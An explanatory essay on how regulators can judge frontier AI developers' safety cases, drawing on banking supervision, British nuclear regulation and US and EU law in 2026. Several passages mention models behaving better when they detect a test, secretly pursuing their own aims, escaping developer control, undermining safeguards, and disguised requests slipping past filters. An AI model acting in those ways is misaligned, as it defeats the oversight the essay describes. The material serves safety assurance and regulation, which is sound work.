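# How regulators can assess the safety cases of frontier AI developers

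## What a safety case is and why it is hard for a regulator to judge

A safety case is a written argument that uses evidence to show, step by step, why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites write them for their regulators. Since 2024, researchers, governments and several companies have proposed using them for frontier AI, the models at or near the highest current level of capability. Only a few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train such models. The fear is that the models could help attackers break into computer networks or build biological weapons, or could escape their developers' control. A regulator that receives a safety case from one of these developers has to decide whether its argument is good enough to act on.

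Safety cases are much older than the AI industry. Britain formally introduced them for nuclear power in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In most other sectors, firms continued to show that their designs were safe by following design rules, until accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach. A firm could follow the rules without ever examining the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case approach, the regulator treats the system as unsafe until the firm has made a convincing argument that it is safe.

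In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues classified the arguments that a safety case for AI could use, in *Safety Cases*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, October 2024) gave the fullest early account of what a safety case should contain and how a company or a regulator could use it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their policies, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on them.

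### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds: which model it covers, who can use the model, for how long, and with which safeguards (measures that lower the chance that a model's abilities lead to harm, such as filters or limits on access). An objective, also called an acceptance criterion, is a test that the system has to pass. It may be a number, such as a maximum yearly chance of a disaster of a given size, or a comparison, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver. Regulators usually set the objectives. The argument breaks each objective down into smaller claims until each claim is narrow enough for evidence to support it. The evidence consists of test results, forecasts, expert judgements and records of how the company works.

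If a safety case doesn't state its scope, a developer could reuse an argument about a closely monitored model for one that anyone can download. If it presents test scores without an argument, readers have to guess why those scores should reassure them.

Frontier developers already publish safety frameworks, which look similar to safety cases. A safety framework is a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all of a developer's frontier models. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger protection. A safety case covers one system in one setting, and it has to show more than that the developer followed its framework, because the framework's thresholds may be set at the wrong levels. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect the developer to justify the framework too.

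A system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes at release. It often implies an argument for safety that the reader has to reconstruct. A checklist of good practice records what the developer did, and a compliance report records which rules it met. A safety case addresses only whether the model is safe enough, and a developer can follow every listed practice and rule and still release a model that is not. Some developers also publish risk reports, which set out a model's risks and explain why the company judges them acceptable. These may or may not have the full form of a safety case.

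### An invented example

The developer, the model and all the figures in this example are invented. Alder, a frontier developer, wants to sell access to a new model, Alder-2. Customers would send requests to Alder's servers and never hold the model. The scope of the safety case is that arrangement, with Alder's filter and account monitoring switched on, for six months or until Alder retrains the model or gives it new tools. The objective is that the release does not add unacceptable cyber risk. Alder takes this to mean that a serious attack on an essential service, such as a hospital or a power grid, is very unlikely to happen because of the model. Three claims support the objective.

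| Claim | Evidence | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ability. Even without safeguards, Alder-2 cannot carry out a complete attack on a well-defended network by itself. | In 40 runs against a simulated company network, the model never completed all the steps. | The simulation resembles real networks, and the testers got the best out of the model. |
| 2. Safeguards. With the filter and monitoring on, Alder-2 gives an unskilled attacker no significant help with the separate steps of an attack. | Outside testers sent 150 disguised harmful requests. Three got past the filter, and the monitoring flagged all three accounts within a day. | Real attackers are no more persistent or inventive than the testers. |
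| 3. Behaviour. Alder-2 does not attack systems on its own initiative while it works for ordinary customers. | In 5,000 simulated office tasks with an easy chance to break into another system, the model never took it. | The model behaves the same way outside tests. |

The layout draws heavily on *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), though that template relies mainly on what the model cannot do. Its argument has two steps, each with an assumption that a reviewer can challenge.

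One step in a safety case is to split a broad claim into narrower ones. Alder has split "no unacceptable cyber risk" into three, which support the broad claim only if they cover every serious route to harm. A new type of attack that nobody thought to test would make the broad claim false even if all three narrower claims were true. Goemans and colleagues address this by asking for evidence that the developer will watch for new types of attack after release, revise the case when they appear and respond in time. Three risks that are each acceptable can also add up to an unacceptable total.

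The other move replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test. Nobody can observe Alder-2 attacking every real network, so the developer tests it on a simulated one. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt the step from the evidence to the claim, a defeater. For example, "the simulated network had no staff watching it" is a defeater if real networks do have staff watching them. Even the count behind claim 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that succeeds in 7% of independent attempts would still fail 40 times in a row in about one of every 18 such series.

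### The main kinds of argument

Each of Alder's claims rests on a different kind of argument. Clymer and colleagues call the three kinds inability, control and trustworthiness.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. Testers acting as adversaries list the ways a user or the model itself might cause the harm. They then design tasks that those plans would require, train the model specifically to do them, and show that it still fails. The developer must also show that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, which is hard because customers can connect it to other software and get it to do more than the testers did.

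In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm and argues that safeguards will prevent it. Testers assume that the user, or the model, will try the best available strategy, and they look for a way past the filters, monitoring and access limits. If they find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried and how inventive they were.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do serious harm but argues that it will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. The evidence is good behaviour across many tests, but it is hard to show that this will carry over to real use. Customers as a group may try harder than any tester did to provoke bad behaviour, and a rare input that never came up in testing may appear among millions of requests. A model may also be able to detect that it is being tested, an ability known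 as evaluation awareness, and behave better during tests than in real use.

Clymer and colleagues add a fourth kind, deference, for a time when people might have to rely on AI advisers that had earned their trust. They expect developers to move through the kinds in this order as models become more powerful. Buhl and colleagues judged in 2024 that only inability arguments had reasonably well-established methods, and that these arguments would fail once models crossed dangerous thresholds. If they are right, the argument that a regulator can check most easily works only for the least dangerous models.

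### Why the regulator starts at a disadvantage

The developer writes the safety case, runs most of the tests and decides what to include. It also employs many of the people who understand the model, and some of what they know is hard to write down even when the law requires them to share it. The safety case can mislead even if the developer acts in good faith, because people who have spent a year building a model and want to release it will tend to notice the evidence that it is safe.

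Some of the gaps are basic. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers worked about a day a week for three months on a public document in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers found the argument unusually explicit for the industry, but the document did not define "severe harm", so they had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the system was the language model alone or included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the company had used the document when deciding to release the model.

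A regulator with legal powers could close most of those gaps by asking. The lack of an agreed measure of AI safety is a deeper problem. Buhl and colleagues give the example of an objective that limits the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to below one in ten million. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% over the period of deployment for a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths. Neither group proposes its figure as a standard, but if the deployment lasts a year, the two examples differ by a factor of 10,000. Goemans and colleagues set no number because they thought nobody could yet reliably check whether a frontier model met one. Alder's "very unlikely" is also hard to check, so Alder and its regulator could agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether the model passes.

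Safety cases are attractive because each developer can choose the argument that suits its model, but this freedom also means a regulator cannot tell which company is safer just by comparing their cases. Some engineers have long warned that the format can give false assurance, and a regulator without the expertise to challenge a case is most exposed to that risk.

### Why banks are the comparison

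Bank supervisors have long faced similar difficulties. They continuously judge complex private firms using partly confidential information, most of it produced by the firms. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision for AI and traces the approach to banking. By supervision he means regulation by officials who can demand non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* calls finance a more illuminating comparison than nuclear power, although a nuclear accident looks more like the catastrophes that people fear from AI. The comparison with finance makes sense because a bank, like a developer that keeps retraining its models, can take on new risks between inspections, whereas a reactor design changes slowly.

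The comparison relies on three ideas from banking. The first is capital, the money that shareholders have put into a bank plus the profits it has kept. The Bank of England's *What is capital?* describes it as a cushion against unexpected losses. Australia's bank regulator, APRA, explains that a bank's capital ratio is its eligible capital divided by its assets, weighted by risk. Take a bank with 100 of business loans, which count in full, and 20 of cash, which counts as zero. If its capital is 10, its capital ratio is 10 divided by 100, or 10%. If 4 of the loans go bad, capital falls to 6 and the ratio to about 6%. If more than 10 go bad, the losses exceed the bank's capital, and its creditors, including depositors, could lose money. Under the US rule, as reproduced by BankersOnline, having this total capital ratio at 10% or more is one of several conditions for a bank to count as "well capitalized".

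Liquidity is a bank's ability to pay what it owes when it is due. The same bank owes its depositors 110 but has only 20 in cash. If they ask for 30 in one day, it cannot call in its business loans in time to pay them, so it is in serious trouble even though its capital is intact. Regulators therefore set a separate liquidity ratio, which the online primer *Bank Regulatory Capital* defines as high-quality liquid assets divided by total net cash outflows.

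A bank's supervisor is the official who examines it. In the United States, some supervisors work for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Under the FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), examiners must have access to all of a bank's records and employees. They examine each bank fully, on site, at least once a year, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition, and they examine large or complex banks continuously. They then grade the bank on a scale called CAMELS, and with rare exceptions the bank may not publish the grade. In Britain, supervisors can also fine a bank, remove its managers or revoke its licence. The Bank of England also runs stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe downturn.

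Sam Woods, the head of Britain's bank regulator, argues in *Clinical supervision* (Woods, 2026) that one reason for this intrusion is that a bank's deposits are debts of the bank itself, so the public cannot separate the service from the health of the company. The comparison is weaker for frontier developers, because a developer can be rich and orderly and still release a dangerous model, and it can go bankrupt without any of its models doing harm. An AI supervisor would care about the company mainly because its staff build, test and maintain the model and its safeguards.

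Bank supervisors have not settled how safe is safe enough either. As Tarullo (2026) points out, removing all risk from banking would choke off lending, so supervisors have to aim for less than absolute safety, but they have no well-defined standard for how much less. When a bank fails, critics can nearly always partly blame its supervisors, but it is hard to establish exactly what they should have done.

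## What regulators can demand and decide

A public body can take one of four roles towards a safety case. It can receive the case for information, check that it complies with the law, approve it before the model's release, or supervise the company continuously.

| Role | Access it needs | Staff it needs | Legal power it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving | The finished document | A few people who can read it and store it securely | To require the document and punish false statements |
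| Checking compliance | Test records and internal policies as well | Lawyers and auditors, with some engineers | To order corrections and impose fines |
| Approving | The model itself, before release, with and without its safeguards | Engineers who can repeat the developer's tests and invent new ones | To refuse a release or attach conditions to it |
| Supervising | Documents, employees, meetings and models at any time, including models that only the company uses | A lasting team that knows the company | To demand information without suspecting a breach, and to require changes |

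Alder, an invented developer, claims that its model cannot carry out a complete attack by itself because the model failed in 40 test runs. An agency that only receives the safety case would have the claim on file and could hold Alder to it after an accident. A compliance checker could confirm that Alder ran the test 40 times and described it honestly, but would then have little ground to object. An approving agency could delay the release until outside engineers had tried to get the model to do more than Alder's testers did. A supervisor might have that power too. If Alder connected the model to a new tool in the third month, taking it outside the scope of the original argument, a supervisor would also probably find out.

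The role that suits a regulator depends partly on how specific its rules are. A rule such as "run this test before release" is easy to check, but it goes out of date and encourages box-ticking. A principle such as "the model should be safe" lasts longer, but somebody has to judge whether the developer has met it. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that lawmakers start mostly with principles, ensure that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and probably move towards rules over time. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it. Safety cases fit this assumption, because the developer proposes the argument and the regulator judges it. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, so they want governments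 to build regulatory capacity urgently. Without that capacity, regulators would have to leave developers to judge their own compliance with the principles.

### Wills's argument for supervision

Supervision gives officials the most discretion of the four roles, so it needs the most justification. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, if the aim matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and if supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

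Wills supports the first condition by arguing that each alternative falls short. Detailed rules quickly become outdated. Liability law, under which a company pays for harm after it happens, deals poorly with harm to a whole society. Voluntary commitments let the company decide whether to release a risky model. The premise that every alternative falls short is the most open to challenge, since a government could combine approval before release with compulsory accident reporting. Wills's partial answer is that supervisors can also learn about abilities that a developer has discovered but not announced, and about models that it uses only internally. An approval process that begins when a company wants to sell a model would miss both.

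On the second condition, Wills points to the immense harm that AI could cause, but accepts that many of the most serious risks are still speculative. He treats this uncertainty as a reason for supervision, because officials can gather information now and delay rigid rules until they know more. A critic could object that it is odd to accept the well-documented dangers of discretion for a speculative benefit. This objection is weaker if supervisors begin by gathering information and gain stronger powers only as evidence of danger accumulates, which is roughly what Wills proposes.

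The evidence for the third condition comes from other fields. Governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection, where companies also know more than officials do. However, nuclear engineers and bankers have widely accepted measures of risk, and AI developers do not. Without such measures, a supervisor will make more mistakes, but a legislator writing fixed rules would also lack them and would find the mistakes harder to correct.

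Wills would have the legislature ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would file regular reports, and supervisors could ask for more, sit in on meetings and interview employees. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

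### Objections and remedies

The best-known objection to supervision is regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee instead of the public. Some officials go easy on a company because they hope to work there. Others spend so much time with its staff that they start to see things as the company does. Supervision makes both more likely, because supervisors have wide discretion, meet the company constantly and do much of their work in secret.

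Wills takes his remedies largely from the regulation of banks. He would have supervisors move to a different company at least every five years, do more of their work away from the company's offices, and wait several years before taking a job with a company they had supervised. They would also examine the same issue across several companies at once. He would divide responsibility between overlapping agencies, have outsiders review the supervisors' work, hire people with different outlooks, and appoint someone to argue the opposite case.

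Some of these remedies undermine supervision. Moving people between companies loses part of what they have learned, and five years is a long time in an industry that replaces its leading models within months. Waiting periods also make it harder to recruit. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. Few who could earn that would take a civil service salary and then accept years of exclusion from the industry. Examining one issue across several companies has neither drawback, and it would let a regulator compare companies, which no single safety case allows.

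A second worry is that regulators might use their discretion arbitrarily. Two developers might submit equally good arguments and get different answers, and neither might know in advance what would satisfy the regulator. Wills mainly proposes designing the agency and hiring its staff carefully, which is a less substantial answer than the one he gives on capture. A duty to give written reasons and a right of appeal would help, but a court can review reasons only against a standard, and nobody has yet settled how low a risk a safety case must show.

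Supervisors would also hold secrets that spies and criminals want. Wills asks for strong security against accidental leaks and deliberate attacks. As a precaution, officials could examine a model on the developer's premises without taking a copy away.

The last objection is that the supervisor's mandate would grow until severe risks became one concern among many. Wills would define the mandate narrowly and leave other problems to other regulators. This works only if those regulators exist. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that in the United States they mostly do not, because Congress never regulated the data and technology markets on which AI depends. They want a single expert agency to cover safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. That agency would fill the gaps but would lack the narrow focus that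 Wills wants.

### Teams that stay with one company

The US Federal Reserve supervises the biggest banks continuously and assigns a separate team to each, though supervision doesn't require either. In 2014, 15 to 20 staff worked exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 people in all. Each team reads daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, meets people at every level from the board down, and occasionally investigates one subject in depth. It looks mainly at how the bank manages its risks, and turns to the underlying data when a question is especially important or when it suspects that the bank's summary is misleading.

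The team would first examine how the developer produced the safety case, asking who could have objected, what happened to objections, and whether managers changed the acceptance criteria after seeing the results. It would then repeat a few of the tests, starting with any that gave surprisingly reassuring results. People who had followed the model for months would know which awkward results were missing from the safety case.

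Continuous work matters because the danger begins before release. A developer may spend months using a new model to write the company's software and help train the next model. During that time, someone could steal the model, or the model could undermine the company's safeguards.

The cost looks manageable while the industry is small. Three to six American companies work at the frontier, and supervising them all with teams the size of the Federal Reserve's would take 45 to 120 people. Even if each earned Thomas's $1 million, their pay would total $45 million to $120 million a year. Finding people with the right skills would probably be harder than finding the money. Regulators who focus on one company at a time could also miss risks that arise between companies. Bank supervisors paid too little attention to such risks before the 2008 financial crisis, and afterwards they did more of their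 work across several banks at once.

### What the law provides in December 2026

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply. Developers that follow it send the AI Office a model report explaining in detail why they consider the model's risks acceptable, how much safety margin remains, and under what conditions their reasoning would no longer hold.

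This covers most of what a safety case contains, including an argument and its scope. The Code doesn't prescribe a step-by-step structure linking each claim to its evidence, and it leaves the developer to define how much risk is acceptable. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act but can do so in another way.

The Commission judges the result, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need its approval before releasing a model. In terms of the four roles, the Commission receives the argument, checks compliance and can intervene afterwards. Its powers to demand information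 would also let it do some of a supervisor's work if it had the staff.

California and New York require less. Ramzanali and Lenhart explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require the biggest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Under SB 53, large developers must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks in a report on each new frontier model. These are parts of a safety case, but neither law requires the developer to join them into an argument that the model is safe enough. In California the attorney general can seek penalties if a developer breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about its risks, but nobody in the state government has to decide whether the framework was good enough.

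New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will be handled by an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department regulates banks and insurers, so it already employs people with long experience of examining companies. The office will assess large developers and publish annual reports. But the Act mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents, and they don't need the office's approval to release a model.

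Other state measures bring in private reviewers. Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, with audits starting in 2028. In California, SB 813 concerns independent organisations that verify AI risks, and Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the state will soon start to designate and oversee them. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. None of the three requires a safety case. An auditor might check only whether the developer followed its framework, or might judge whether the framework and the evidence justify the release. These two tasks give very different levels of assurance.

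### Proposals for a federal regulator

No federal law requires a frontier developer to submit a safety case. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary of the Trump administration's legislative proposals, describes a plan to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. In June 2026 the president signed an order under which companies would take part voluntarily in federal review of their models, according to Fortune (2026). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before release.

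Yet the government has already stopped a release. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next one. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government was able to act like an agency that approves releases without following the procedures such an agency would. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

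In July the US administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models with the industry's help, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed something similar for AI.

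Thomas's own proposal, made in April, sets out the design in the most detail. Every frontier developer would have to obey the body's rules. Its examiners would audit a model's whole life, from choosing training data to monitoring after release, and a model would have to pass a set of safety tests before deployment, even inside the company. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the government agency above it and then to a federal court. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the work. Thomas says little about written arguments, but a fixed set of tests cannot replace them, because somebody still has to explain why passing the tests means the model is safe enough.

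The constitutional objection is that Congress may not give a private body the power to make binding rules unless the government controls how the body uses it. Thomas would therefore have a government agency approve every rule, and notes that some courts have suggested the agency must also be able to edit the rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA enforces federal securities laws built up over nearly a century, and that federal courts have tied its legitimacy closely to the SEC's oversight. An AI body would have no comparable laws to enforce unless Congress wrote them.

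Agency oversight makes it harder to keep the new body independent of politics. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency overseeing the body would answer to the president. Thomas would instead make the private board independent. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. But an agency with enough control to satisfy the courts may also have enough to impose the president's wishes. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the agency could edit rules and require it to give reasons that a court could review, which would ease this conflict but not remove it.

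The body would also need independence from the companies. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, and Thomas would likewise give independent members a majority of two or three. Each new independent member would need the support of both groups, which would keep out people whom the companies cannot respect but might also keep out their toughest critics. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA has policed brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedom over pay and procedure, but he doubts that it ever would.

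Other proposals differ mainly in how easily the government could stop a model. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with lawmakers would let the government block a model only if there were an imminent risk that it would cause $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring the case, and only federal judges in Washington could order the halt. A safety case approach requires the developer to prove that a model is safe, but this bill would leave the government to prove that it is dangerous. The draft would also let developers pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts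 of the draft.

At the other extreme, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced bills in September that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The House version would pause advanced development until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Neither bill has become law.

### The accord and the embedded evaluators

For now, American developers have made promises to the federal government instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary one-page accord. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* lists its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports. Kumari points out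 in *US AI accord* that it neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method.

On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to meet by then. An auditor would examine whether the controls work as intended, which is useful evidence for a safety case that relies on safeguards. But the auditor would report to the company's board, and the accord does not assign any public body to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

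Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could see early test results, internal disagreements and unreleased models, much as a dedicated supervisor would. But the evaluator would have no legal power to delay a release, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can send them away. Evaluators would be much more useful to a regulator if the law protected their access and let them report concerns to the government without the developer's permission.

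## How low a risk is low enough

Alder, the invented developer, claims only that a serious attack is "very unlikely". One official might take that to mean one chance in 100 a year, and another one in a million. Until somebody settles the meaning, the regulator has no basis for passing or failing the safety case. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that a developer that states no limit still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders then find the limit hard to examine. A stated limit also makes it obvious if the developer later weakens its standards.

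### Kinds of criterion

The most direct criterion is a numerical limit on the chance of a given harm. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a limit of one in 10 million a year for events that kill at least 1,000 people. The same limit can apply to any model and any kind of argument, so a regulator could use it to compare developers. But applying the limit requires someone to estimate the chance of harm, which is difficult.

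A capability threshold replaces the harm with something testers can measure, such as whether the model can complete an attack on a simulated network. Many countries do something similar for nuclear reactors by setting a target for damage to the core. A threshold alone does not determine how strong the safeguards must be for a model above it. Stelling and colleagues want developers to pair each threshold with a required strength of safeguard, and to justify the pair by analysing how the harm would come about. Alder's pair might require its filter to stop 99% of disguised harmful requests if the model ever completes the simulated attack. The filter stopped 147 out of 150, or 98%, so it would fall just short.

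British law requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". They have to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The standard rises whenever somebody invents a better or cheaper safeguard. On its own, however, this duty sets no upper limit on risk, so a developer could take every practicable precaution and still release a model that is far too dangerous.

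A regulator could instead require a new system to be no more dangerous than the technology it replaces. This works best when both do the same job, as a self-driving car and a human driver do. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that even then the comparison is often ambiguous. A new factory alarm may miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, and its operators may need different training. A frontier model does so many jobs that Alder could choose whichever baseline made the model look safe, such as a search engine, a hired hacker or last year's model.

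Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk against competitors, and they warn that this could lead the whole industry to weaken its standards together. The developers' reasoning is that withholding a new model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. That may be true of a single release, but every developer can make the same argument, and the least careful company would then set the standard for all of them. A regulator has less reason than a company to accept the argument, because it can restrict all the models sold in its country at once.

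### How Britain regulates nuclear risk

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) combines numerical limits with the duty to keep reducing risk. Its inspectors judge safety cases using ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014). For each type of risk, the principles set a Basic Safety Level, which a new plant should at least meet, and a much lower Basic Safety Objective, which reflects modern standards. The table gives radiation doses in millisieverts.

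| Risk | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Dose to an employee who works with radiation, in normal operation | 20 a year (legal limit) | 1 a year |
| Dose to a person outside the site, in normal operation | 1 a year (legal limit) | 0.02 a year |
| Death of any one person from accidents at the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

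Suppose an operator estimates the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people at one in a million. That is ten times lower than the level and ten times higher than the objective. The operator must consider each further safeguard and install it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The higher the risk, the more disproportionate the cost must be to justify leaving a safeguard out. The operator cannot rely on a cost-benefit calculation alone to justify this. If the risk is below the objective, inspectors stop pressing for improvements and only check that the operator's argument is valid, but the operator is still legally required to make any improvement that is reasonably practicable.

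Of the upper limits, only the two dose limits are law. An older plant that exceeds one of the others may keep running if its operator can show that no practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term and has a plan to reduce it as soon as possible. Otherwise, inspectors consider shutting the plant down.

ONR also tells inspectors to treat the figures as approximate guidelines. Inspectors should avoid arguments about whether a refined calculation would bring an estimate just under a target, because a small change in a number does not make an unsafe plant safe. When a plant only just meets a target, they should take a pessimistic view of the estimate. ONR's draft of a new edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps the accident figures but replaces the lower objective with a "regulatory focus level", which inspectors should not view as a target. ONR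 expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

An AI regulator could copy this structure more easily than the figures. The general limits behind ONR's numbers came from industrial data, and the limit for large accidents drew on a 1990 report about a planned power station, Hinkley Point C. AI developers have no comparable record of accidents and few established practices against which an inspector could judge what is reasonably practicable. ONR's accident limits apply to one site, whereas people all over the world may use the same AI model.

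### What clean tests can prove

The limit that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration has the same yearly chance as ONR's objective for large accidents, though it applies to events at least ten times as deadly. To see whether testing could show that a model meets it, let p be the chance that the model fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A reviewer who wants 95% confidence can reject any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

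(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

By this rule, 300 clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To support a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. Alder's 5,000 office tasks without a break-in support a claim that the rate is below about 6 in 10,000. If customers gave the model a million tasks with the same easy opportunity to break in, about 600 break-ins would be compatible with that evidence.

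For a limit on the yearly chance of catastrophe, one trial is a whole year of real use, with all of that year's customers and attackers. To be 95% confident that the chance is below one in 10 million, the regulator would have to observe three divided by that limit, or 30 million years, without a catastrophe.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem in aircraft software, for which a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive. But they calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run without failure for some time, should give only even odds that it will run for as long again. To give even odds of a billion more hours without failure, that person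 would need to have watched it for a billion hours already, or more than 110,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, engineers increased the total testing time almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs another long run without failure before anyone can be confident in it. Frontier developers change their models constantly, which weakens the evidence from earlier trials.

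The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use, but attackers look for inputs that the testers missed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers allow many more simulated trials. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and scores the results correctly. That doubt is greater if the model can recognise a test.

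### Estimating what nobody can test

Nuclear operators estimate the chance of accidents too rare to measure directly by listing the sequences of faults that could cause one, estimating the chance of each step and combining the results. Alder could try the same. Suppose that one group a year seriously tries to use its model to kill more than 1,000 people, that the safeguards fail to stop one such attempt in 1,000, and that one in 10,000 of the attacks that get through would succeed. Multiplying these invented figures gives a yearly chance of a successful attack of one in 10 million.

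Nobody has good data for any of the three numbers, and multiplying them can make the risk look lower than it is. A filter and a monitoring system that each miss one attempt in 30 will together miss one in 900 only if their failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because inputs that were hard for one version tended to be hard for the others. Similarly, a disguise that gets an attempt past Alder's filter may also get it past the monitoring.

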